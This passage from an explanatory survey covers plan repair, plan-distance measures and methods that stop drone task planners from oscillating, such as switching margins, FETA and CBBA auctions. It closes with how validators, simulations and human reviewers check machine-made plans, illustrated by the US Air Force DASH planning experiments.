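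This count ignores order. If the drone photographs B before A but all the actions stay the same, the distance is zero, even though the commander receives the photographs in the opposite order. *Plan proximity* (Patrón and Birch, 2009) corrects this by finding the longest sequence of actions that appears in the same order in both plans. For the plans (A, B, C, D) and (Y, A, C, Z), that sequence is (A, C). Two actions are missing and two are new, and dividing these four changes by the eight actions in both plans gives a difference of 0.5. Reordering (A, B) to (B, A) also gives 0.5, while the ordinary count gives zero.

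Patrón and Birch also compare the situations the two plans should end in. They list every fact about the world that could be true or false, then count how many differ between the two situations. The final score combines this count with the difference between the action sequences, using weights the designer chooses. Two drones might carry out similar actions but finish at different bases, which matters if another mission needs one of them next.

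Moving a photograph from 10:00 to 10:40 also adds nothing to the distance unless the action's description includes the time. Similarly, if the description names the drone, giving the task to another drone counts as two changes, one action dropped and one added. If it doesn't, the reassignment counts as zero changes, even though two crews have to change what they are doing.

Two plans can also use the same actions for different reasons. Talamadupula and colleagues suggest comparing causal links as well as actions, which would show that a task now relies on a different relay. But counting the differences still gives a changed waypoint and a cancelled rescue the same score unless somebody assigns weights.

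### The evidence for repair

In the worst case, repairing a plan is no more efficient than making a new one, as Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023) note in *Plan Commitment*. In practice, repair has usually done well. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared planning from scratch with a repair method based on the planner LPG. Repair kept more of the original plan and produced plans more efficiently.

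Those experiments changed the situation only before the plan started. Goldman and colleagues extended the LPG repair method to also handle disruptions during a plan, and tested it alongside SHOPFixer. Across three types of task and more than 700 planning and repair problems, repair again took less computation than planning from scratch and changed less of the plan.

Neither of these repair methods guarantees the smallest possible change. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (Saetti and Scala, 2022) presented the first method that does. It rewrites the problem so that an ordinary planner can solve it, with no penalty for reusing an action from the old plan and a penalty of 1 for each added or dropped action. The solution with the lowest total penalty is then the plan with the smallest distance from the old one. In the ten-action example, the repair would have a penalty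 of 5 and the new plan 11, so the planner would choose the repair.

Saetti and Scala took problems from the 2018 International Planning Competition and changed the starting situation by carrying out one, two or five random actions. They gave each planner 30 minutes per problem, once to plan from scratch and once to solve the rewritten problem. The planners solved the following numbers of problems:

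| Planner | Problems | From scratch | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A*, no guidance | 318 | 118 | 189 |
| A*, with a simple estimate of remaining cost | 318 | 125 | 234 |
| Delfi1 | 318 | 243 | 229 |
| Lama | 348 | 247 | 263 |
| BFWS | 348 | 173 | 175 |

A*, a standard search method, tries the options with the lowest total penalty first. Reusing actions from the old plan carried no penalty, which steered the search towards the old solution and helped it greatly. This advantage shrank as the situation changed more. After one random action, the unguided version solved 74 of 106 problems by repair and 39 from scratch. After five random actions, it solved 49 by repair and 37 from scratch.

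The guarantee applies only to the first three planners, which search until they can prove that a solution is optimal. Lama and BFWS stop at a good solution. On a group of problems called Termes, Lama's attempted repairs were further from the old plans (an average distance of about 1,160) than its new plans were (about 605).

The three planners with a guarantee produced much smaller changes. In the Spider problems, for example, Delfi1's average distance fell from 36 to 12. An extension of the method takes several approved plans and looks for the plan closest to any of them.

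The revised plan closest to the original may still be a poor one. The rewritten problem replaces ordinary action costs, such as fuel and flying time, with penalties for changing the plan. Keeping nine of a drone's ten planned actions might make it fly an extra hour.

### What counts as a repair

Hierarchical planners split large tasks into smaller ones, so they can confine a repair to one branch of the plan. If the drone can't photograph bridge B from the east, the planner can look for another way to photograph B without changing the rest of the mission. If no other way works, it moves up a level and reconsiders the whole inspection.

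*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) tests three such methods: SHOPFixer, IPyHopper and Rewrite. SHOPFixer uses causal links to find future failures. IPyHopper simulates the rest of the plan and fixes each failure as it appears. Rewrite builds a new planning problem whose solution must begin with exactly the actions the vehicle has already carried out.

The methods differ on whether a vehicle may retry a task. Suppose a satellite has calibrated a camera and pointed it at a target, and then the camera loses its calibration. SHOPFixer and IPyHopper treat the preparation as a failed task and calibrate again. Rewrite rejects this repair because the planner's written methods require an observation between two calibrations, so the problem has no solution under Rewrite.

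Zaidins and colleagues compared the plan-repair methods SHOPFixer, IPyHopper and Rewrite on problems about satellites, planetary rovers and factory orders, disrupting each plan at a random point. They repeated every problem 50 times with a limit of 300 seconds. On the satellite problems, SHOPFixer and IPyHopper repaired every plan, while Rewrite repaired between 60 and 85 per cent. IPyHopper was generally faster on easy problems because it did less preparation, but SHOPFixer did better on harder ones. On the last rover problem, for example, SHOPFixer succeeded every time, while IPyHopper succeeded 36 per cent of the time.

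Rewrite solved all the factory problems but was usually the slowest. Its results need some caution because researchers involved in the comparison had developed SHOPFixer and IPyHopper, but had to write their own version of Rewrite since no working one was available. They also note that Rewrite's original developers had not yet tried to make it efficient. The tests measured success and speed, not how much of the original plan each method kept.

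The satellite example may be the most useful result for a mission planner. A repair program can report that no repair exists when a person would simply try the task again. Staff need to know whether that report means the mission is impossible or only that the program's rules don't allow a retry.

### Commitments to others

Some researchers argue that similarity is the wrong goal. Suppose two repairs each drop two actions and add two, so both have a distance of 4 from the original plan. One changes two waypoints on the drone's way home. The other sends the photographs to headquarters instead of to the convoy, which is left waiting for them.

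Talamadupula and colleagues argue that a new plan should respect the old plan's commitments to others, as well as any payments made in advance for it. In their example, the Mars rover Spirit relies on the rover Opportunity to transmit the results of an experiment. Opportunity can change its route as long as it still collects the results and sends them to Earth. The planner can treat each commitment as an optional goal, which lets it break a commitment when keeping it isn't worthwhile.

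This works only if the planner has a record of the commitments. Babli and colleagues point out that each agent would have to publish its plan beforehand, and the others would have to reply with the parts they relied on. Communication may be too poor for that, or some agents may want to keep their plans private.

Babli and colleagues measure how far a repair departs from the resources in the old plan, such as vehicles, docks or charging points, rather than from its actions. If a drone has booked a charging pad, a repair that uses the same pad leaves the other pads free for the agents that booked them. Their planner, C-TFLAP, looks for repairs of this kind. In their experiments, it kept more commitments than repair based on similar actions. Fewer other agents also had to revise their plans when they could avoid failure, and agents that couldn't avoid it lost less time.

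Reusing the same resources does not guarantee that promises are kept. The drone could return to the same pad an hour late and block the next user, or it could keep every booking and fail to deliver the photographs.

Keeping the new plan similar to the old one still helps the people who have to check it. Goldman and colleagues note that large changes in response to small problems confuse users. A reviewer has to examine every difference, including those that break no commitment, so displaying the changes clearly helps but doesn't remove the work. The planner should therefore penalize broken commitments and extra reviewing separately. If no one has recorded the commitments, staying close to the old plan is a reasonable precaution, because it will preserve some of them even though the planner doesn't know what they are.

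### The frozen window

Some actions start too soon for a new plan to change them. Suppose planning takes 30 seconds, checking takes one minute, approval takes two and transmission takes 30 seconds. The new plan reaches the drone four minutes after the trigger, so the drone needs a frozen window of at least four minutes, which is a near-term stretch of the plan that ordinary updates may not alter. Convoy drivers who need fifteen minutes' notice to change roads need a longer window.

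SHOPFixer also freezes part of a plan, but only the actions that have already happened. A frozen window also covers upcoming actions, so the planner has to start from the situation it expects at the end of the window. At 60 km/h, the drone covers 4 km in four minutes, so a plan that started from its position at the trigger might begin by turning it round.

A longer window gives people more time to prepare, but it also commits them to older information. The drone's safety margin lasts seven and a half minutes after a sighting of the air-defence vehicle. If the latest sighting is four minutes old when a four-minute window begins, the margin runs out half a minute before the window ends. The system needs a newer sighting, a wider margin or a faster approval process that allows a shorter window.

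Emergencies have to override the window. If the vehicle appears directly ahead, the drone must turn away at once. Designers can list such emergencies in advance and pair each with a response that needs no new plan, such as holding position or turning back. An enemy who forges a warning can then delay the drone but can't choose a new route for it. The list has to stay short, because the window offers no protection if staff can override it for any update.

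A frozen window also limits the repeated switching that noisy data can cause, though only for the actions inside it.

### When the old plan's premise has failed

Suppose a flood destroys bridge B. The smallest repair to the drone's plan removes the step of photographing B and changes nothing else. Every remaining action still works, so a validator would accept the result. But the commander wanted the photographs to choose between two bridges, and now there is only one. The drone might be more useful checking the road to bridge A or looking for a ford.

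Causal links wouldn't reveal this problem unless they included the task's purpose, because photographing A doesn't depend on B. The list of assumptions in the earlier table would reveal it, since the last entry is that the commander still has to choose a bridge. Repairing a single task is usually enough when a fact supports only that task, but the planner should start again when the fact supports the goal or the whole approach.

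False data can undermine many tasks at once. Suppose seven of a plan's ten tasks rely on reports from a drone that turns out to be under enemy control, but only one of those reports has proved false so far. Repairing only the task that used the false report would leave six others dependent on the same drone. If the software records the source of each report, it can withdraw all the drone's reports together and detect that most of the plan is no longer supported.

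Where computing is cheap, the planner can produce both a repair and a new plan, then compare them:

total cost = flying time + (w × plan distance)

Here w is the number of minutes that each change adds for the people who review and follow the plan. Suppose the repair takes 60 minutes with a distance of 5, and the new plan takes 48 minutes with a distance of 11. The new plan is better if w is below two minutes, and the repair is better above that. The comparison makes sense only if both plans serve the current goal. If the convoy has turned back, the drone doesn't need either set of photographs, even if the repair would change very little.

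## Why plans oscillate and how to stop it

When a planner compares the current plan with an alternative at every update, and the two are almost equally good, small errors in the data can keep changing which one ranks higher. The vehicle sets off for one target, turns back for the other, and turns again at the next update. Engineers call this churning. It wastes time and fuel, and in the worst case the vehicle never finishes either task.

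*Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* (Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues, 2009) compares a planner that reacts at once to every new measurement to a control system that tracks the noise in its sensors. It also warns that constant reassignment may lead human operators to make more mistakes. If an officer needs two minutes to approve a change and the planner changes targets every two minutes, many plans will be out of date by the time he approves them.

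### How noise turns a vehicle round

Suppose the drone in the river example has enough battery left to photograph only one bridge. A photograph of bridge A is worth 10.0 points to the commander and one of bridge B is worth 9.8. The software can only estimate these values, and at each update it makes new estimates, each with an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5.

The difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71, which is more than three times the true difference of 0.2, so B looks better 39 per cent of the time. A planner that always follows the higher score changes target whenever the higher-scoring target differs from the one in the previous update. The chance of this is 2 × 0.39 × 0.61, or about 48 per cent, so the planner changes target about 14 times in 30 updates.

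If the drone starts midway between the bridges, 5 km from each, and flies at 60 km/h, it can reach either one in five minutes. If it gets an update every minute and turns around whenever the scores reverse, it takes about 18 minutes on average, even though the choice between the bridges is worth only 0.2 points.

Churning usually fades as the vehicle gets close to one target, provided the scores take flying time into account. Suppose a photograph's value falls by 0.1 points for each minute of flight needed to reach its target. A minute's flight towards A and away from B then raises A's value by 0.1 and lowers B's by 0.1, so A's lead grows by 0.2. In one of Bertuccelli and colleagues' simulations, however, a drone settled on a target only near the end of its mission, after most of the waste had occurred.

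### The switching margin

A simple remedy is to require the new plan to beat the current one by a set amount, called the switching margin. If the drone is flying to A, the planner changes to B only if:

estimated value of B − estimated value of A > m

Here m is the margin. The same rule applies in the other direction once the drone is flying to B, so the drone keeps its current target unless the other bridge leads by more than m. Control engineers call this hysteresis, and have long used it to stop machines from switching rapidly back and forth between two modes. *Eureka* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents for scientific research. It uses two separate thresholds because, with a single threshold for changing in both directions, small estimation errors can cause repeated switching.

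A margin of 1.5 cuts the chance that the planner leaves A from 39 to about 0.8 per cent per update. Over 30 updates, there is still about a 22 per cent chance that it leaves A at least once. The margin also makes a mistaken first choice harder to correct. If the first estimates favour B, the drone has only about a 3 per cent chance of changing to A at each later update. Here the drone loses 0.2 points from that mistake, much less than it would lose from repeated turns.

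This also makes the planner slower to respond to real changes. If cloud moves in over A and makes B better by 1.0, the planner has a 24 per cent chance of switching at each update, so it waits about four updates on average. About one time in nine, it waits more than eight. With one update a minute, the aircraft flies 4 km towards the wrong bridge during an average wait.

The right margin depends on the size of the errors. If their standard deviation is really 1.0 instead of 0.5, the planner has an 11 per cent chance of leaving A at each update, and the margin of 1.5 no longer gives much protection. But a margin large enough for a poor sensor makes the planner needlessly slow to switch when the sensor is good.

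### Filter-embedded task assignment

Filter-embedded task assignment, or FETA, adjusts the resistance to change according to how much the plan has been changing. Alighanbari, Bertuccelli and How proposed it in 2004 for teams of drones. The planner first gives each possible pairing of vehicle and task a value, then subtracts a penalty for every change from the previous assignment. In a simple form, it maximises:

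Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ − Σ βᵢⱼ|xᵢⱼ − x°ᵢⱼ|

Here cᵢⱼ is the value of vehicle i doing task j. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if the new plan gives that task to that vehicle and 0 otherwise, x°ᵢⱼ is the same variable for the previous plan, and βᵢⱼ is the penalty if the two differ. When a drone switches from task A to task B, it drops one task and adds another, so two variables change. Two penalties of 0.75 therefore have the same effect as a switching margin of 1.5.

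The planner then compares the new assignment with earlier ones and sets the penalties for the next update. Alighanbari describes this online tuning as the method's distinguishing feature. The tuning makes the planner behave like a filter that lets slow changes through and blocks rapid ones. The designer can choose which frequencies to reject. Measurement noise tends to reverse a choice every update or two, while a real change in the situation usually lasts longer.

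A hypothetical rule could multiply the margin by 0.8 at every update and add 0.5 whenever the target changes. After one isolated change, the added margin shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.16 in five updates without another change, and the planner soon becomes responsive again. If the target changed at every update, the margin would approach 2.5, but the growing margin would make changes rare long before it got there. In long quiet periods, the margin falls to almost nothing, and noise can start a new burst of switching unless the rule also sets a fixed minimum.

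Bertuccelli and colleagues later replaced the penalty with a bonus for keeping a task. The planner adds this bonus, Δ, to the value of each task a drone already has. They tested this with two simulated drones and three targets, adding random errors to the targets' values. Without the bonus, one drone kept switching between all three targets and finally settled on target 2, although target 1 was the best choice. With the bonus, it settled on target 1, and the other drone's path wavered only slightly at the start.

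In another example from the same work, the planner without the bonus first gave one drone all three targets, then only target 3, and then targets 1 and 2. With the bonus, the assignment settled into the best division of the work by the fourth time step. Bertuccelli and colleagues chose this small case because it was easy to follow, and they called the results preliminary. The two examples show that the method can work, but they don't measure its average gain over many missions.

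Alighanbari also combined FETA with robust planning, which allows for errors in the data in advance. Suppose another target, C, has an estimated value of 10.2 with an error of 2 points, while A has a value of 10.0 with an error of 0.5. A cautious planner that subtracts the error from each estimate values C at 8.2 and A at 9.5, so the two are no longer nearly tied. FETA then damps any remaining switching. Alighanbari found that the combined method, called RFETA, performed better than either method alone.

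Recent work on plan repair also penalizes changes to the plan. *Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (2025) weighs these penalties against completion times. *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (2026) describes an assembly system that keeps its plan until it detects an event, then changes as few assignments as it can.

### Showing that the assignment is already the best

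A penalty for changing plans alters the planner's objective, so it can keep a worse plan in force. Michael, Wood and colleagues (2020) raise this problem in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for the Linear Assignment Problem* and offer a method that leaves the objective unchanged. They calculate how far all the estimates can be wrong, simultaneously and independently, before a different assignment becomes the best.

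In one example, three vehicles have to do three tasks. The best assignment has an estimated total cost of 29 and the next best 80, a difference of 51. The estimates may be too low for the three chosen vehicle-task pairings and too high for three alternative ones, so as many as six errors can add up. If no estimate is off by more than 8.5, which is 51 divided by six, the assignment with the lowest estimated cost also has the lowest true cost.

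The software can run this test at each update and stop reassigning vehicles once the test succeeds. If the targets stay still and the vehicles fly the shortest routes, any later change can only add to the total distance. Michael and colleagues point out that stopping also saves the computing time needed for further assignments.

But the test is least likely to succeed near a tie, where churning is worst. For the two bridges, the same calculation allows an error of only 0.1 in each estimate, and errors are usually about five times that size. The planner would still need a margin or some other rule until the drone got close enough to one bridge for the difference to grow. The method also needs a firm limit on the errors, which nobody can give for a report that an enemy may have planted.

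### Smoothing, holding and waiting

Designers can instead reduce the noise before it reaches the planner. Averaging the last four estimates of each bridge's value halves the standard deviation, from 0.5 to 0.25. B still looks better 29 per cent of the time, but successive averages share three of their four measurements, so the planner changes target less often, about six times in 30 updates instead of 14. If designers combine this averaging with a margin of only 0.75, the chance that B looks good enough to justify leaving A falls to about 0.4 per cent at any update.

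Averaging helps only if the errors are largely independent. If a badly calibrated camera overstates B's value for an hour, the average of the last four estimates will be just as wrong. Averaging also mixes old data with new, so the first estimate after a sudden change makes up only a quarter of the average.

A minimum holding time, or dwell time, makes the vehicle keep a new plan for a set period. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a robot controller with two such limits. One sets the shortest interval between calls to the planner, and the other sets how long a changed plan must stay in force before it can be replaced. A holding time caps the number of plan changes in a given period, whereas a margin only makes changes less likely. With a hold of ten updates, the drone cannot change target more than three times in 30 updates, however noisy the estimates are.

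Holding a plan does not improve the choice. When the hold ends, B again has a 39 per cent chance of looking better, unless the planner has averaged its estimates during the hold. If a real change happens at a random point in a ten-update hold, the planner also can't respond for about five updates on average, however large the change is.

Another version makes the planner wait until the new option has looked better several times in a row. *VORL-EXPLORE* (2026) combines this rule with two thresholds for robots that explore an unknown area. Each robot switches between following a planned route and reacting directly to its surroundings only after a set number of consistent readings. If it still switches frequently, it makes a short manoeuvre to break the pattern.

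The table compares three rules for the bridge example. It gives the average number of updates before the planner leaves A:

| True position of B | Follow the top score | Margin of 1.5 | B ahead five times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse by 0.2 | 2.6 | 123 | 183 |
| Better by 0.5 | 1.3 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Better by 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Better by 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Better by 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

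The margin and the five-in-a-row rule protect about equally well against small errors, but they differ most when the situation changes a lot. A planner with a margin reacts to a large improvement almost immediately, while one with the five-in-a-row rule always needs at least five updates. The margin is therefore better when large changes are usually real. The five-in-a-row rule suits sensors that occasionally produce a wildly wrong reading, because a single bad estimate can't make the drone turn.

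Replanning less often also reduces churning. If the planner runs at every fifth update, it makes six choices in 30 updates and changes target between two and three times. *HULK* (2026), on coordinating large robot teams, replaces fixed-interval replanning with three triggers: a team has finished more than half of its assigned tasks, someone has specified a new mission, or part of the team reports that it cannot carry out its work. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) reallocates work when a robot completes a task, so noise in a position measurement can't trigger a new round. The method still worked in tests on real robots with moderate sensing errors.

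These triggers do not affect which assignment the planner chooses once it is running. If one drone finishes its task while another is halfway to bridge A, the planner may still redirect the second drone to bridge B because of a tiny difference in scores. A margin favoring tasks already under way prevents this, as does a frozen window long enough to include them.

Switching planning methods can also cause churning. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) describes a robot team that switches from an optimal planner to faster, less exact ones when the computing load rises. A holding time and separate thresholds keep it from switching back and forth near the limit. Each switch is also risky because the robots keep moving during it, and for a short time neither method's guarantees apply. In simulations with rising and falling loads, the team switched to simpler planning and recovered as the load fell. The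 simulations took the planners' running times and costs from earlier benchmark results instead of running the planners.

### Teams that act on old messages

A team can oscillate even without noise. Suppose drone 1 is flying to bridge A and drone 2 to bridge B. Each chooses its target once a minute, but a message between them takes slightly longer than a minute to arrive. If a drone's data indicate that both are going to the same bridge, it switches to the other one.

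At 10:00 the wind changes, and both drones correctly decide to swap. At 10:01 drone 1 is flying to B, but its latest message from drone 2 is from 9:59, before the swap. According to that message, drone 2 is also going to B, so drone 1 turns back to A. Drone 2 has an equally old message and turns back to B. At 10:02 each receives the message sent just after the first swap, detects another conflict, and turns again. The drones keep swapping even though each bridge always has exactly one drone assigned to it.

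A holding time longer than the message delay stops this oscillation. If both drones keep their new targets for three minutes, their messages will by then show the current assignment, and neither will detect a conflict. A switching margin of 1.5 points does not stop it, because each drone calculates that a second photograph of the same bridge is worth almost nothing and that the other bridge is worth about 10 points, a difference far larger than the margin.

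Recording when each message was sent solves the problem more directly. Drone 1 can then compare both drones' targets at 9:59 and find that they were different bridges. If the drones do choose the same bridge, they also need a rule that treats them differently, such as letting the lower-numbered drone keep the target. Otherwise they may both switch to the other bridge at the same time.

A team could also agree on a common operating picture before anyone chooses a task. Alighanbari studied one method for this, the Kalman Consensus Algorithm, in which each drone gives more weight to information that its teammates are more certain about. The original version reached the intended answer only on very special networks, so he extended it to much more general ones. But Bertuccelli and colleagues point out that agreement takes time, and the situation may change before the team reaches it. Small remaining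 differences can also lead to conflicting choices.

### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

It may be easier for vehicles to agree on who does each task than on every fact about the world. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) takes this approach with the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA). Vehicles bid for tasks without a central auctioneer, and each vehicle can win several tasks.

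In the first phase, every vehicle builds its own list of tasks, called a bundle. For each available task, it finds the place in its route where the task would add the most value, and bids that amount. It may take a task only if its bid is higher than the best one it knows of. It then repeats the calculation for the next task until its bundle is full or it can't outbid anyone.

In the second phase, vehicles exchange three lists with their neighbours, which give the highest bid for each task, the vehicle that made it, and the time of the latest information from each team member. For each task, fixed rules determine whether the receiver copies the sender's entry, clears its own, or leaves its own unchanged. The vehicles then repeat both phases until the bundles stop changing.

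A vehicle that loses a task must also give up every task it added afterwards. Suppose drone 1 bids 8 to photograph A, then 5 to photograph B on the way home from A. If drone 2 then bids 9 for A, drone 1 has to drop both tasks, because its bid for B assumed that it would already be at A. Drone 1 can then work out what B is worth if it flies there directly, and make a new bid, perhaps 7.

CBBA produces an assignment in which no two vehicles have the same task, even when they have different information about the situation. This guarantee requires that a task never becomes more valuable to a vehicle because the vehicle has already taken on other tasks. Tasks that lose value the later a vehicle arrives meet this condition, since extra stops can only delay the vehicle. The condition fails for a pair of photographs that is useful only if the same drone takes both, because taking on the first makes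 the second more valuable.

The theory also guarantees at least half the value of the best possible assignment, and Bertuccelli and colleagues report that in tests the auction came within 93 per cent of the best. Both figures measure value by the scores that go into the auction. If drone 1 has an old position for the air-defence vehicle, it may win bridge A with a high bid and fly into danger, even though the assignment is free of conflicts.

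The algorithm needs a network that can carry every bid to the whole team, directly or through other vehicles. If jamming splits the team in two, the halves can hold separate auctions and each send a drone to the same bridge. The auction may also keep restarting if noisy new scores arrive after every exchange, so the software should hold the scores fixed until the bidding ends.

In the version Bertuccelli and colleagues describe, a vehicle timestamps a neighbour's message on receipt, so a delayed message can make an old bid look current. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2013) extends a later version, in which vehicles do not have to synchronise their messages, to handle more of the problems of running it in real time.

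The original CBBA churned because its bids were very sensitive to noise. Bertuccelli and colleagues therefore added their bonus for existing tasks to the bids. A drone that already has bridge A in its bundle bids A's estimated value plus Δ, while its teammates bid without the bonus, so the drone is harder to outbid for work it has already started. The guarantee against conflicts depends on a condition that the bonus doesn't affect, so the auction still settles.

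In a larger simulation, three Predator drones chased cars across a map of Baghdad. The cars' movements came from GPS tracks of 40 real cars in Lubbock, Texas. The planner updated the routes every ten seconds, and the drones' immediate plans stayed largely stable even though the cars kept moving. The scores favoured nearby cars, which probably helped. The simulation did not yet include errors in the cars' positions or lost messages, so it was a much easier test than a real battlefield would be.

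CBBA is fast enough for frequent updates. On a 2009 desktop computer, it planned and displayed routes to 50 fixed targets for up to eight drones in less than three seconds. *Dynamic Task Assignment of Multiple Heterogeneous Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Based on Consensus* (2025) extends CBBA to search-and-rescue tasks that have deadlines or need several aircraft, and uses Bayesian estimation to handle uncertain data.

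### What an adversary can gain

Bertuccelli and colleagues note that an adversary can deliberately create ambiguity to make a team replan missions needlessly. A small deception is enough when two options are nearly tied. In the bridge example, raising B's apparent value by 0.3 makes it look better than A on average. This shift is smaller than the ordinary error in a single estimate, so the consistency tests described earlier would rarely detect it. By reversing the shift from time to time, the enemy could keep the drone flying back and forth until its battery ran low.

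A switching margin makes it harder for an enemy to trigger plan changes with false data, because the data must produce a much larger difference in scores. But it also gives the enemy time, since the drone may continue towards destination A for many updates if A becomes worse than the alternative by slightly less than the margin. The loss is small if the scores measure the harm correctly, but if they leave out the risk to the drone, the loss from the delay can be far larger than the margin.

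An enemy can also exploit adaptive penalties. Causing a series of pointless changes raises the penalties in a system such as FETA, which makes the planner slow to respond when something important happens later. Designers can limit this by setting a maximum penalty as well as a minimum. A long, predictable holding time has a similar weakness, since an enemy who sees the drone turn knows how long it will keep its new course.

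A cap on the number of target changes limits the damage from a manipulated tie. For example, after three changes in 30 minutes, the drone could keep its current target and ask a person to decide. The count also serves as a warning. With a margin of 1.5, a drone that starts towards A has less than a one-in-500 chance of changing target four times in 30 updates because of ordinary noise. If it does, either the noise is worse than the designers assumed or someone is interfering with the data. The software can then check whether all the changes depended on the same source and, if so, stop accepting changes based on that source alone.

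Responses to urgent threats need to be exempt from switching margins, holding times and limits on change. If the switching margin delays the response by four minutes, and planning, checking, approval and transmission take another four, the new plan arrives after the drone's seven and a half minutes of protection have run out.

As with the frozen window, the exemption should cover only a short list of emergencies with prepared responses, and any change of target should still have to meet the usual margin. Turning away in an emergency shouldn't count towards the limit on changes, because an enemy could otherwise use false alarms to exhaust the limit and leave the drone unable to avoid a real threat.

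## Checking a machine's plan before it is used

Switching margins and holding times can keep a plan stable, but a stable plan may still be bad. Before using a plan, staff need to know whether it follows the rules of the planner's model, such as those on fuel, timing and compatible equipment. They also need to know whether that model matches the world and whether the plan serves the commander's purpose.

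A plan can fail on any of these points. If the drone in the river example has a 45-minute battery, a 50-minute route breaks the model's rules. A 40-minute route satisfies them, but it may lead past an air-defence vehicle that the map shows in the wrong place. If the convoy has turned back, a safe 40-minute flight to both bridges no longer serves a purpose.

### Validators, simulations and reviewers

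A plan validator is a program that works through a plan one action at a time. It starts from the recorded situation, checks that the conditions for the next action hold, and then updates the situation with that action's effects. For a simple PDDL plan with actions a₁ to aₙ, it uses three rules:

pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁

sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ \ del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ)

G ⊆ sₙ

Here sᵢ is the set of facts that are true after action aᵢ, and s₀ is the starting situation. Action aᵢ needs the facts in pre(aᵢ), makes those in del(aᵢ) false, and makes those in add(aᵢ) true. The plan is valid if the facts each action needs are true when it starts and all the goals in G are true at the end.

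Validators can check quantities in the same way. Suppose the drone takes off with 45 minutes of battery and has to land with at least five. If its three flights take 12, 20 and 10 minutes, it would land with three minutes left, so the validator rejects the plan and marks the flight home as the step that failed. Checking a plan is much easier than making one, because the validator follows one sequence of actions instead of searching through many.

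The validator in this example uses a single flying time for each leg, whereas a simulation runs the plan many times with different winds, speeds and delays. Suppose the plan delivers the photographs at 10:42, three minutes before the deadline, and the actual delivery time varies with a standard deviation of three minutes. The plan passes the validator but misses the deadline in about 16 per cent of simulated runs.

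Simulations need many runs to reveal rare failures. If a plan succeeds in all of n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That is about 3 per cent after a hundred successes and 0.3 per cent after a thousand. These limits apply only to the simulated world. If the simulated air-defence vehicle never moves, extra runs won't show how the plan performs against a real one that moves.

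A human reviewer can use knowledge that nobody has put into either program, such as a radio call about the convoy. The table shows how the checks differ:

| Problem | Validator | Simulation | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route exceeds the battery's capacity | Catches it | Catches it | May miss it |
| A strong wind would make the drone late | Misses it if it uses average speeds | Catches it if the wind varies | May catch it |
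| Cloud will block the camera, but the model has no rule for cloud | Misses it | Misses it unless the simulator includes cloud | Catches it with a forecast and knowledge of the camera |
| The map shows the air-defence vehicle at the wrong bridge | Misses it | Misses it if it uses the same map | Needs another source |
| The convoy has turned back | Misses it if the goals are unchanged | Misses it if the goals are unchanged | Catches it if the news has arrived |

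Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued for starting with narrow uses of AI because reviewers do best when they already know roughly what a good answer looks like (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*). Reviewers can err through automation bias, which is relying too much on a program's recommendations, or algorithm aversion, which is distrusting them too soon (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

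### DASH-2: fast plans with missing factors

The US Air Force has compared planning software with its own staff in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). After the first experiment, in 2025, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

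The second, DASH-2, was held that summer and dealt with choosing weapons and aircraft for a given target. Six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build their tools. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that led the experiment, told reporters that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three.

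Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of an infrared-guided weapon proposed for use in cloudy weather. Such weapons home in on heat, which cloud can hide. A validator without a weather rule would have passed the plan if the weapon was in range and suited to the target. Once somebody adds the rule, the validator can apply it to every later plan, provided the weather data are right.

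Henley gives a more favourable official account in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, writing that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. This doesn't necessarily contradict Claude, since the staff's plans may have contained mistakes too. He blamed the two-week limit, which left developers no time to build in all the checks.

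The number of plans also makes them hard to check. Henley reports that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, one person would need 100 hours to review 6,000 of them. If 70 per cent were valid, the reviewer would have to reject 1,800.

Checking even ten plans can take longer than writing three. If a reviewer needs five minutes per plan, ten plans that a machine produced in eight seconds take 50 minutes to check. Software can do some of this work by rejecting plans that break known rules and ranking the rest, but a reviewer who looks only at the top three is also relying on the ranking.

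### DASH-3: 97 per cent against 48

DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British personnel. The tools had to produce fuller plans, including the refuelling, surveillance and other support that an attack would need. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people wrote. The software took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

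The Air Force scored the plans itself. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* also reports that people and software received the same briefing material, about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of weapon performance. The company behind the best tool put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages before its software used them.

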